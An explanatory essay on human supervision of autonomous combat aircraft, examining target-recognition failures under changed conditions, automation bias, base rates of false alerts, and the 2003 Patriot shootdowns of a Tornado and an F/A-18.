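# Human control of autonomous combat aircraft in unanticipated environments

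## How autonomous combat aircraft are supervised, and what can go unforeseen

An autonomous combat aircraft is an unmanned armed aircraft whose software plans and flies parts of a mission without continuous human commands. A supervisor in another aircraft's cockpit or at a ground station sets its tasks, watches it and can intervene. Several countries are developing such aircraft. China designed its stealthy GJ-11 to be directed from a J-20 fighter, and Turkey's jet-powered Kızılelma fired a long-range air-to-air missile in a November 2025 test. The United States is developing unmanned jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, for its fighter pilots to direct.

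Most armed drones of the past twenty-five years have been remotely piloted. A crew on the ground flies the drone over a radio or satellite link, watches the video from its camera, picks the target and fires. Automation helps with the flying and not much else. A loitering munition is a flying warhead that circles over an area until it has a target, then destroys itself in the attack. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) notes that Israel's Harpy NG can search an area for enemy radars for up to nine hours, and that nobody has to intervene after launch. An autonomous combat aircraft carries its weapons separately and returns to base. It can attack several times in one sortie or not at all, which gives the supervisor more chances to change its orders but also more situations to understand.

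### Which functions the software performs

An aircraft is rarely autonomous as a whole. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) recommend asking whether each function is autonomous. They use the sequence that air forces call the kill chain: find an object, fix its location, track it, target it (choose it for attack), engage it (release a weapon at it) and assess the result. A person or a machine may perform each step, while flying and navigation continue throughout. Software could take off, route the aircraft around a storm and land it again while a person found all the targets and fired all the weapons by video.

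In one of its modes, the British Brimstone missile searches a "kill box", an area the operator marks out, and picks the object to hit by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that the early Brimstone had only this mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

It also matters which task the software performs. Lundgren and Wood consider it much less troubling for a machine to track a target that a person has identified than for a person to track a target that a machine has found. In the second case, any misidentification occurs before the person takes over. Automatic target recognition software makes these identifications by finding objects in sensor data and classifying them, for example as tanks, trucks or missiles.

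Lawyers and diplomats use "autonomous weapon" more narrowly than engineers use "autonomous aircraft". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses the term for weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) excludes autonomy in navigation or in locking on to a target that a person has already defined. The US definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, is similar and expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. A jet that flies its whole mission alone therefore meets both definitions if it fires unless somebody objects, but not if it waits for permission to fire.

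### Approval, veto and no supervisor

Suppose an air force sends one aircraft to search a mountain valley for a mobile anti-aircraft missile launcher. The supervisor is a fighter pilot eighty kilometres behind it. Twenty minutes into the search, the aircraft's recogniser labels a long vehicle under some trees as a launcher. The vehicle is a lorry carrying drainage pipes.

Under approval control, the aircraft may not attack until a person approves the attack. The pilot sees an image of the vehicle, its label, its position on the map and perhaps a confidence score, and can approve, refuse or order a closer pass. If the pilot is busy evading a missile, or the radio link drops, the aircraft does not attack and the lorry survives. A real launcher would also survive, and might shoot the aircraft down.

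Under veto control, the pilot sees the same picture on the same screen, but the system proceeds unless the pilot stops it within a set time, say thirty seconds. If the pilot is distracted for that long, the lorry is destroyed. The same happens if the link breaks, unless the designers have made the software treat loss of contact as a veto.

With no supervisor, the pilot chooses the valley, the hours of operation and the type of target before the search begins, then has no further role. No one receives images to check. The ICRC says the user of such a weapon cannot determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. Military writers often call the three arrangements "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

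Under approval control, the pilot can still approve an attack on the wrong target. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* lists three ways in which a controller's awareness fails, and the lorry illustrates all three. The pilot may not know that the recogniser confuses pipes with missile tubes. The pilot may know this but accept the label anyway, which is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not flag. Or the pilot may not know that a road crew is working in the valley, and so lack the context to doubt what looks like a launcher. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that automation bias gets worse when the person's only role is to override a choice the machine has already made. They add that faster weapons can reduce a veto to a formality.

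The other half of automation bias, in which operators miss what the machine does not flag, is harder to correct by requiring human approval, because each request covers only what the software puts forward. If the software fails to detect people standing behind a lorry, it will not draw a box around them to alert the operator.

### Four kinds of surprise

An unanticipated environment is any set of conditions that the designers, trainers, testers and mission planners did not consider. The lorry is an example of the most familiar kind, a scene unlike the training data. A recogniser learns from a finite set of images, which may not include an unfamiliar load, a different season or a vehicle half under a net. The software still returns a label, and its confidence does not necessarily fall when the scene is strange, so the supervisor may get no warning.

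The aircraft itself can also change, as when ice builds up on a wing, a control surface jams or a camera shifts in its mount. Commands that suited the undamaged aircraft may then stall it or send it off course, and a supervisor eighty kilometres away does not feel the vibration that would alert a pilot on board. Writers on autonomous weapons have given this less attention than errors of recognition. Lundgren and Wood do raise it as a matter of wording. Read strictly, a rule about weapons that "can" select and engage targets would exclude a malfunctioning weapon, so they include "if properly functioning" in their own definition.

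An enemy may deliberately create unforeseen conditions. Jamming drowns out radio or navigation signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Lundgren and Wood note that many such attacks cover an area rather than target a single platform, so one jammer could cut several aircraft off from the same supervisor at once. An enemy can also deceive the recognition software directly. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that testers deliberately fooled image-recognition systems into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a human operator would easily catch.

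Jamming can also change the form of control mid-mission. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement from weapons whose software does "last mile targeting", for instance after they have lost the link to their operator. An aircraft of the second kind might leave its base under approval control and then, because the enemy has jammed its link, attack with no supervisor.

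The hardest unforeseen change for a machine to detect is one that affects whether an attack is justified. The sensors, recognition software and aircraft may all work perfectly without detecting it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while carrying soldiers, then returns to purely civilian use before the strike. Attacking it would then be wrong even if the software identified it correctly. Soldiers who surrender or are wounded raise the same difficulty, since their protection can change within moments. Amoroso and Tamburrini add the case of an enemy who moves a mobile radar from empty land to a site near a school or hospital. A radar-hunting weapon would still find its intended target, despite the civilians nearby.

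A supervisor with a clear picture and a minute to decide has a fair chance of recognising that someone is surrendering, or that a load is pipes rather than weapons. The supervisor can do little if the communications link is jammed, and perhaps nothing if a control failure wrecks the aircraft in two seconds.

### Learning before and during operations

Much of this software learns its behaviour through training. In offline learning, the training ends before the system goes into use. Engineers freeze the program, testers examine it, and the aircraft flies with the version they examined. That version may still fail in an unfamiliar scene, but another copy should fail there in the same way.

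In online learning, which legal writers also call in situ learning, a system keeps training during operations, so its experience changes its behaviour. This could help an aircraft in an unanticipated environment adjust to conditions missing from its training data. But each adjustment makes the aircraft less like the version that was tested. Lundgren and Wood think that weapons that learn in real time almost certainly cannot undergo the testing that militaries need before fielding them, and the ICRC warns that a user may be unable to understand or predict a weapon whose functioning changes after activation.

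An aircraft can update its information without learning online. For example, if it detects a new radar and plots a route around it, its information about the world has changed but its rule for choosing routes has not. Lundgren and Wood blur this distinction somewhat when they criticise Taddeo and Blanchard's rival definition of autonomous weapons. They say it is illegal to deploy a weapon that changes its own "internal states", which, taken literally, would rule out any weapon with a navigation computer. Their argument is much stronger against weapons that rewrite the rules by which they act.

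In an intermediate case, engineers can collect recordings after each mission, retrain the software on the ground and load a new version overnight. This is still offline learning, because the software doesn't change in flight. But the aircraft then flies with software that hasn't passed the tests the earlier version did, unless someone repeats them after the update.

### What counts as meaningful human control

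Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power to direct the use of force and answer for it. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British organisation Article 36 with putting the idea at the centre of the debate, and they think the idea succeeded partly because it is vague. States that disagree on much else can endorse it, but they disagree about when people must exercise that control.

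On the strictest view, a person must decide on each attack. This rule deals with the lorry and the surrendering soldiers, provided the person can see them. But it would also forbid defences such as Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun, which shoot down incoming missiles and shells faster than anyone could approve the shots. Amoroso and Tamburrini observe that hardly anyone has objected to these defences on legal or ethical grounds.

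Others hold that people can exercise control earlier, through the design of the weapon, limits on where and when it may operate, and the commander's decision to deploy it. The Dutch government has defended a version of this view, called the "wider loop", in which control at the planning stage can be enough. In the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's precise version, which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, a commander controls an outcome if giving some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and withholding that order would prevent it. A commander who sends an aircraft against a radar in an empty desert may well meet that test.

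The argument then depends on the "relevantly similar" condition. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander must be confident that the real battlefield matches the one in the plan, and this confidence fades in cluttered, fast-changing environments. They accept planning-stage control, within limits, for targets that people have located beforehand, but find it largely unhelpful for targets that turn up during the mission. The ICRC asks commanders to allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike, and wants tight limits on targets, area and duration to make that possible. Such limits reduce the chance of surprise, but they do not help when something unforeseen still happens within the permitted area and time.

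Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the amount of control needed depends on the weapon and the setting. They want states to agree on rules that set the level of control according to the mission, where it takes place and how the system works. A veto might be enough for a purely defensive system that shoots at objects. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making call for more control because they make behaviour harder to predict. Under this proposal, a person must select the target, alone or from the software's suggestions, unless states have agreed on an exception. Even approval control over the lorry would need an exception, because the software has picked the target and the pilot only confirms it. The distinction seems small in practice, since a list of suggestions may have one entry, but it makes the person responsible for choosing, which may be some protection against reflexive approval.

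Governments have not settled whether people can exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the United Nations talks in Geneva asked them this question. In September 2026 the talks produced a consensus report that requires control and human judgement. In the discussion that followed, according to an unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control, and Russia wanted to leave the forms of control to each state. Türkiye, according to another United Nations transcript, does not read the text as requiring constant direct control in every phase of use. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version no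 longer refers to predictability and reliability. This is a problem for anyone who relies on control before launch, because commanders can control in advance only what they can predict.

Studying a particular aircraft, recogniser or missile battery is more informative than further general argument. For each one, it helps to ask three questions. What was unforeseen, and by whom? What could the supervisor perceive and do in the time available, as opposed to what the procedure allowed on paper? Had the system's behaviour changed since its testers last examined it?

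## A US Air Force target recogniser that failed under new conditions

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. The program did well on familiar imagery. When it received data from a different sensor at a different angle, it was right about 25% of the time while still reporting 90% confidence.

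Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* is the original source for both figures, though Simpson's own wording was "maybe about 25 percent of the time". The 90% is the program's confidence while it was failing, not its earlier score on familiar images, for which the article gives no number. The article calls the change of conditions a subtle tweak, but it was larger than that suggests. The first sensor looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, and the second looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the account can't show which of them caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data.

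Some retellings contain errors. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* wrongly describes the target as a surface-to-air missile, and Military Times says the 25% figure came from "real conditions", although Simpson was describing a test.

Neither Simpson nor the article named the model, the sensors, or the number of images or classes, and no technical report on the test appears to be public, so it is hard to say how bad 25% was. It would be no better than guessing for a program choosing among four types of missile, and it could be worse than guessing for one that only had to detect whether a missile was present. If Simpson meant that a quarter of the program's alerts were real missiles, the result might even be respectable for a search of mostly empty land.

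### How a recogniser reaches a label

Recognition usually starts with detection, in which software marks the regions of an image that may contain an object. If it misses a vehicle, later steps cannot recover it. A neural network then converts each region into features, a list of numbers that summarises the image. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) used networks that produce between 384 and 2,048 numbers per image. Training adjusts the network so that images of the same class produce similar lists. Nobody specifies what the numbers should describe, so some may capture the shape of a tank's turret and others the grass around the tank.

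The last layer of the network turns the features into one raw score for each class. A function called softmax then converts the raw scores into percentages that add up to 100%:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Here $a_k$ is the raw score for class $k$ and $p_k$ is its percentage. The class with the highest percentage becomes the label, and a screen would typically display that percentage as confidence. The system raises an alert if the percentage exceeds a threshold, say 85%.

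Suppose the only classes are launcher, truck and tank. A clear image of a launcher gets raw scores of 5, 2.5 and 1.5, which softmax converts to 90% for launcher. Then the aircraft passes a drilling rig, which resembles nothing in the training data. Its raw scores are 1, −1.5 and −2.5. These are much lower, but the gaps between them are the same, so softmax again gives 90% for launcher. The percentage compares the known classes with one another and doesn't measure whether the object belongs to any of them. Engineers can add an "other" class, but it will only cover the kinds of object they thought to include.

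Unknown objects that look like known ones cause the most trouble. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to overlap between the features of the unknown object and those of a known class, which leads the network to assign the object unjustifiably high confidence. Human reviewers are also likely to find these objects the hardest to tell apart.

Simpson's program failed in a slightly different way, since its targets were missiles in both parts of the test. From overhead, a missile has a different outline and shadow, so its features can land in a region that training never covered, where the scores mean very little. Engineers call a detector calibrated when, for example, its predictions with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection under changed conditions, calibration often breaks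 when conditions change, and the scores can end up too high or too low. The usual repair needs a labelled sample from the new conditions, which nobody has in an unanticipated environment.

### Tests with a new scene, angle or disguise

Outsiders can't rerun Simpson's test, but researchers have run many comparable ones on public radar images. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes from along an aircraft's flight path into a picture, and it works at night and through cloud. MSTAR has been the standard set of SAR test images for about three decades. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon research agency DARPA produced it in the 1990s, and it covers ten military vehicles, including the T-72 tank. In the usual test, a network trains on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees below the horizontal, then identifies the vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees.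 Modern networks get about 99% right.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because something in the ground around each vehicle reveals its type. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the centre of every MSTAR image, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on what remained. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Researchers had been warning about this problem since 2004.

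Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, built a harder replacement dataset. They used a drone to take radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, from all sides and at four depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down). When the training and test images came from the same mix of conditions, the best of ten networks scored 96.4%. The best score was 33.6% when the networks were trained on sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested on city, factory and woodland scenes. It was 29.0% when they were trained on views from one sixth of the compass and tested on the rest, and 21.3% when they were trained at a depression angle of 15 degrees and tested at 60. Changes to the radar itself lowered scores much less. The best score was 89% after a switch of frequency band and 85% after a switch of polarisation (the orientation of the radar waves).

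Shaya's study, from November 2026, examines the causes of these drops. The network scored 96.8% on the scenes it had trained on and 22.8% on new ones. With everything except the vehicle blanked out, it scored 30.8% on the new scenes. The background that had helped in training therefore lowered its accuracy on new scenes, but removing it recovered only a small part of the loss. Liu and colleagues point out that buildings can throw radar shadows across a vehicle and that trees add echoes, which would change the image of the vehicle itself. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background more than one pretrained on ordinary photographs, and scored only 16.8% on the new scenes.

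Shaya varied only the viewing angles and kept the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% at 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The last figure is very close to Simpson's. The match is a coincidence, since the sensors and classes differ, but it makes the failure Simpson described seem ordinary.

Shaya also tested a reference library with gaps, and the result may be the most worrying one for military use. The network had images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle, but it had seen the other ten types only from 45 degrees away. It named those ten correctly just 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had images at the test angle. It mistook about 90% of their images for one of the 30 types it had seen from that angle. It identified those 30 types correctly 69% of the time, so it would have seemed fairly competent to a user.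 An air force's library is likely to have similar gaps because, as Defense One notes, pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are hard to get. Shaya calls the errors confident, but the study reports only the labels and not the confidence scores, so it doesn't reproduce the part of Simpson's story about confidence.

Evidence on changed vehicle configurations is older and weaker. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes an MSTAR test that uses different versions of the T-72 and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. Liu and colleagues say that many algorithms have already reached peak performance on that kind of test, but this isn't very reassuring given how much MSTAR's backgrounds reveal. The newer benchmark has no equivalent test.

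The best recent test of concealment uses photographs. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how accurately the detector identifies each vehicle and draws a box around it. It scored 86.6 on vehicles in the open and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage lowered the score most, followed by netting. The pictures were mostly ground-level close-ups in which a person could plainly see the vehicle, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The task would presumably be harder from the air.

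Stein and colleagues then used an image-editing model to paint foliage and netting camouflage onto some of the training pictures. The score on real camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, and scores in the open didn't fall. For multi-spectral camouflage, which the editing model drew badly, the same method lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9, until the team tuned the editing model on 14 real examples. The method therefore helps against disguises that engineers have anticipated and can depict, but it would not prepare the recogniser for a new one.

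All these tests use public data and fairly small training sets. Military recognisers with classified libraries may do better, but outsiders cannot check.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system could avoid many of these errors by returning "unknown" when an input differs too much from its training data, but this difference is hard to measure. Awais and colleagues compared several methods on radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They removed one type from the training data, then checked whether an uncertainty score could pick it out. Their measure is, in effect, the chance that a random image of the unknown type gets a higher uncertainty score than a random image of a known type, so 50% is no better than chance.

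The simplest method treats low softmax confidence as a sign that a ship is of an unknown type. Its scores ranged from 42% to 75% across two datasets and three ship types. In three of the six tests it scored below 50%, which means the networks tended to be more confident about ships they had never seen than about ships they had. Another method runs the image through the network ten times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. It scored between 49% and 52%. Measuring how far an image's features lie from the average for the nearest known class worked best overall, but its scores ranged from 88% for tankers in one dataset to 48% for tankers in the other. All these figures overstate typical performance because each comes from whichever of six models did best.

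Engineers also have to choose a cut-off for treating an object as unknown. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained networks on some of the MSTAR vehicles and treated the rest as unknown. With one of their methods, a cut-off that sorted 95% of one group correctly got 22% of the other group wrong. With only a twentieth of the training data, that error rose to 93%. Swapping which five vehicles were known and which were unknown, with a similar amount of data, moved it from about 60% to 92%. Engineers must set the cut-off using the unknown objects they have, and Lee and Kim's results suggest it may not suit the ones the system later encounters.

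Newer general-purpose vision models do better on clear photographs. *Which Dwarf Is This?* (2026) tested whether image-matching software could reject photographs of statues missing from its reference set. With the cut-off set to accept 90% of known statues, the best model still accepted 22% of unknown ones, and the worst accepted 67%. Comparing the best match with the other candidates reduced the best model's figure to about 8%. Recognising military targets by radar is probably harder, because radar images are noisier than photographs and targets, unlike the statues, may be deliberately disguised.

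Shaya proposes a simpler safeguard for changes in viewing angle. The software always has the angle of the aircraft's own radar, so it can check how far that is from the angle of the nearest library image of each candidate class, and pass the decision to an analyst when the gap is large. This could have detected the change of angle in Simpson's test. It wouldn't help with netting or a new type of vehicle, which don't show up in the radar's settings.

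### Why most alerts can be false

Even a recogniser that works exactly as specified can be wrong in most of its alerts if targets are rare. Suppose the software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100, or 1%, are targets. With a 95% hit rate it raises alerts for 95 of the targets. With a 5% false-alarm rate it also raises alerts for 495 of the 9,900 other objects. The supervisor receives 590 alerts, and 95 of them, about 16%, are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of targets, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

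$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

| Share of targets | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts per 10,000 objects | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 95 of 590 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | about 10 of 509 | 2% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 950 of 1,400 | 68% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 4,750 of 5,000 | 95% |
| 1% | 99% | 5% | 99 of 594 | 17% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 95 of 194 | 49% |
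| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 95 of 105 | 91% |
| 1% | 60% | 20% | 60 of 2,040 | 3% |

Raising the hit rate from 95% to 99% barely changes the result, while cutting the false alarm rate to 1% triples it. The last row uses invented figures for an unfamiliar scene in which both rates get worse. Every image in the ten-class MSTAR benchmark contains one of the ten vehicles, so a score of 99% doesn't show how often the network would mistake a barn for a tank.

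The same arithmetic can make the confidence score misleading. A recogniser's scores might be perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the objects are targets, so that nine in ten objects scored at 90% are targets. If the aircraft then searches an area where only one object in a hundred is a target, an object with the same score has about an 8% chance of being a target, provided nothing else has changed, but the screen would still show 90%. If Simpson's 25% was the share of alerts that were right, it would be better than the 16% in the example.

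Under approval control, the supervisor has to refuse 495 of the 590 alerts. Reviewing all 590 at thirty seconds each takes almost five hours. If the supervisor approves 95% of the real targets and catches 90% of the false alarms, about 90 approved attacks are on targets and 50 are on something else. More than a third of the approved attacks are then mistakes, even though a person has checked each one.

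That calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that the person's mistakes are independent of the software's. Both can mistake a lorry carrying pipes for a launcher, and automation bias would make things worse. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives a more hopeful example. Software flags an unarmed person as a threat, a human reviews the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. The reviewer can see the mistake in the footage, but mistakes are harder to see in radar images. Only someone with good training and experience can pick out the subtle differences between radar images of targets, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026). A fighter pilot with half a minute to spare is unlikely to have that expertise.

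### Comparisons with human observers

People also misidentify targets, so the software's error rate is hard to interpret without a human error rate for comparison, and few such comparisons are available. Military Times reports that Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so Maven may well have improved since.

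On those numbers the analysts were clearly better, though they still got about one object in six wrong. Military Times gives no figure for human accuracy in the bad weather, where the comparison would matter most because cloud and haze hamper people too. The analysts were also specialists in reading images, unlike a pilot who checks alerts between other tasks. But people are less likely than copies of the same software to all make the same error.

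The 60% and 84% figures don't show how well an analyst performs with Maven's help. An analyst might catch most of the software's errors, or might trust it too much (automation bias) and do worse than one working alone. To find out, testers would have to give the same unfamiliar images to people, the software, and people using the software. No public test of a military recogniser seems to have done this.

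## The Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based air defence missile system. Its crews have already done in combat what the supervisor of an autonomous combat aircraft would have to do. They had a minute or less to decide whether to believe software that classified objects on radar as threats. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people aboard. Investigators published summaries of both losses, so the shootdowns are among the best documented cases of people supervising automatic classification in war.

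A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station. The radar follows each object in the air as a "track". Software compares the track's speed, path and other characteristics with criteria for aircraft and several kinds of missile, then shows the result as a symbol on the operators' screen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes of operation. In semi-automatic mode the operators must approve an engagement, while in automatic mode they can only veto it.

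John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He recounts that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among ordinary air traffic, and when it was fielded in 1984, the Army's guidance was that crews should not use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to control each step, and the Army came out of the war confident in that mode.

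### The Tornado, 23 March

According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait shortly before three in the morning after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew, on watch for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their system sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no answer. The track now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

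Identification failed on both the Patriot battery and the Tornado. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries but had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The Tornado's Mode 4 had passed a ground check, but the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any queries during the mission. The board suspected a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. Pilots had a procedure for flying home without identification friend or foe (IFF), but this crew didn't know they needed it. The board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. It also listed the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, although loading them would have made no difference if the Tornado's whole transponder had lost power.

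The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. As written, they matched a Tornado coming in to land. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes the algorithm as trained on an unsuitable data set, but the British summary refers to criteria programmed by people. The failure therefore differed from that of the Air Force's missile recogniser. The Patriot software seems to have correctly applied rules that were wrong for that airspace.

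The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which could have saved the aircraft. Nobody else was well placed to intervene, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

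The board uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was on its own, not that it was in automatic mode. Its summary describes the crew launching the missile but doesn't name the mode. Bode and Watts say the US used automatic mode in this war, so it is unclear whether the crew approved the shot or let the system fire.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

Two days after the Tornado loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents. In this case a person made the misidentification, under much the same time pressure.

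By then commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could classify and select targets but could not shoot until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays the official summary from US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the air defence command centre, and the centre designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected it and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was protecting. Each report made the other operators more confident that the track was a missile. The centre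 then ordered the launch of two missiles, and Lieutenant Nathan White died in his aircraft.

In Hawley's account, the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either didn't know the mode or forgot it under pressure. This is compatible with the other account of the order, because in automatic mode an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire.

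The accounts are harder to reconcile on what the operators saw. Central Command reported in its summary that they mistook the jet for a missile, but did not explain how. Hawley says there was no missile, only a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18 instead. Ding adds that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could generate such "ghost tracks". Hawley's version explains more, since a jet on its way home doesn't fly much like a ballistic missile. If the radars were interfering with each other, a second detection was not independent evidence, and the agreement between the batteries meant much less than the operators supposed.

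The public accounts don't record whether anyone queried White's transponder. A working transponder might not have helped, because a false track has no aircraft at its position to reply. The accounts also don't record how long the director had to act. The director could have withheld the order or stopped the engagement after launch, since operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to do so. Hawley thought this was hindsight and doubted that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone.

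Putting the launchers on standby was supposed to change the human role from vetoing launches to something closer to approving them. A person did take the decisive step, but thought it was only preparatory.

### Rules for a missile attack in a sky full of friendly aircraft

Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles in Iraq. It was not assigned to shoot at aircraft, though it was allowed to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, judged that it did its main job well. Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened their areas, succeeding against eight and probably the ninth. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. According to the panel, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. The panel considered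 this design right for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the war that took place.

The arithmetic is the same as for a target recogniser that searches mostly empty land. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft on only two of 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but there were so few real missiles that friendly aircraft made up two of the 11 targets it engaged, or 18%. (Ding's figure of 25% also counts the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot didn't fire.) About 60 batteries were monitoring the sky, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone.

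Planners could have reduced the opportunities for error. The British board found that the Tornado followed the published speed and height for its return, but that the procedure did not account for the Patriots' locations or the reach of their missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors. These make the supervisor less dependent on a correct label, because they keep friendly aircraft out of places where a wrong label is dangerous.

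The military as a whole had foreseen nearly all of this. Mode 4 had performed badly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Ding notes that Patriot had mistaken aircraft for anti-radiation missiles in operational tests, and that the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. Pilots also knew of the danger. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last email home, listed avoiding Patriots among his main concerns. The environment was unanticipated mainly for the Patriot crews, who had to make the decisions.

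### What the crews had practised

After the shootdowns, the Army's air defence commander, Major General Michael Vane, asked how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the resulting study, found that after 1991 the Army had reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews, apparently on the theory that a more automatic system needed less skilled operators. Bode and Watts cite an account in which a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire on the Tornado.

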